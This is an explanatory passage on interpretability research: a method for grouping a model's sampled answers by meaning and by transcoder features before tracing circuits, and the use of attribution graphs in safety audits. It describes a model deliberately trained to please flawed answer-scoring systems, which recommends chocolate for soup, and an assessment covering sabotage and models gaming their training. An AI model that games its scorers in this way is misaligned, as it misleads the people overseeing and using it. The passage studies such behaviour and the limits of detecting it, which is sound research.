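Each of these traces explains one output that someone chose. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, object that the model could have continued the same prompt in many ways. A mechanism found for one answer might not apply to a paraphrase of it, because answers with the same meaning might depend on different features.

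They propose sampling the model's answers before tracing any of them. For each of 300 ambiguous questions, they drew 500 answers from Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. They described each answer in two ways, by its meaning and by how strongly each transcoder feature in the prompt raised or lowered the score of its words. Then a program grouped the answers by minimising

cost = H + β × [γ × D_meaning + (1 − γ) × D_features]

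H is larger when there are more groups of similar size. Each D measures how much the answers within a group differ, in meaning or in the features behind them.

When Cho and colleagues grouped answers by meaning alone, the groups often mixed different patterns of features, and grouping by features alone mixed different meanings. This supports their objection, because neither description can replace the other. Their combined method had the lowest total D in 94% of the settings they compared, but that is less informative because they designed it to keep D low. They also report steering evidence that the features linked to a group affect the model's preference for that group's answers.

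Here, "different mechanisms" means only that features contribute different amounts to the words of different answers. All 500 answers follow the same prompt, so the model's internal activity on the prompt is identical for all of them. Cho and colleagues average each feature's contributions over all the words in an answer, so a single score can mix several steps.

β largely determines the number of groups, which researchers don't set directly. Suppose a group holds 40% of the probability and could split into two equal halves. The split adds about 0.28 to H. If it lowers D_meaning by 0.05 and D_features by 0.40, and γ is 0.5, the saving is β × 0.225. The group stays whole when β is 1 and splits when β is 2. Cho and colleagues present this as a way to examine answers at different levels of detail, and recommend choosing a group and then tracing its circuit. Researchers then don't need to pick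 an answer in advance, but someone still has to write the question.

### Choosing prompts for a safety assessment

Who picks the prompts matters more when researchers want to find problems they don't already know about. In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to please the flawed systems that scored its answers. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

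The graph showed that features representing the scoring systems' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths ran directly from general cooking features, such as those for herbs, to "chocolate". Training had apparently built in the habit separately. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The mechanism surprised the researchers, but they asked about soup because they already knew of the bias.

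In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had experimented with attribution graphs, alongside other interpretability tools, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The assessment covered risks such as sabotage and models gaming their training. A graph can help explain a troubling response, but a person or another program has to find that response first. Lindsey and colleagues had warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important computations, so a search that used it and found no problems would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.
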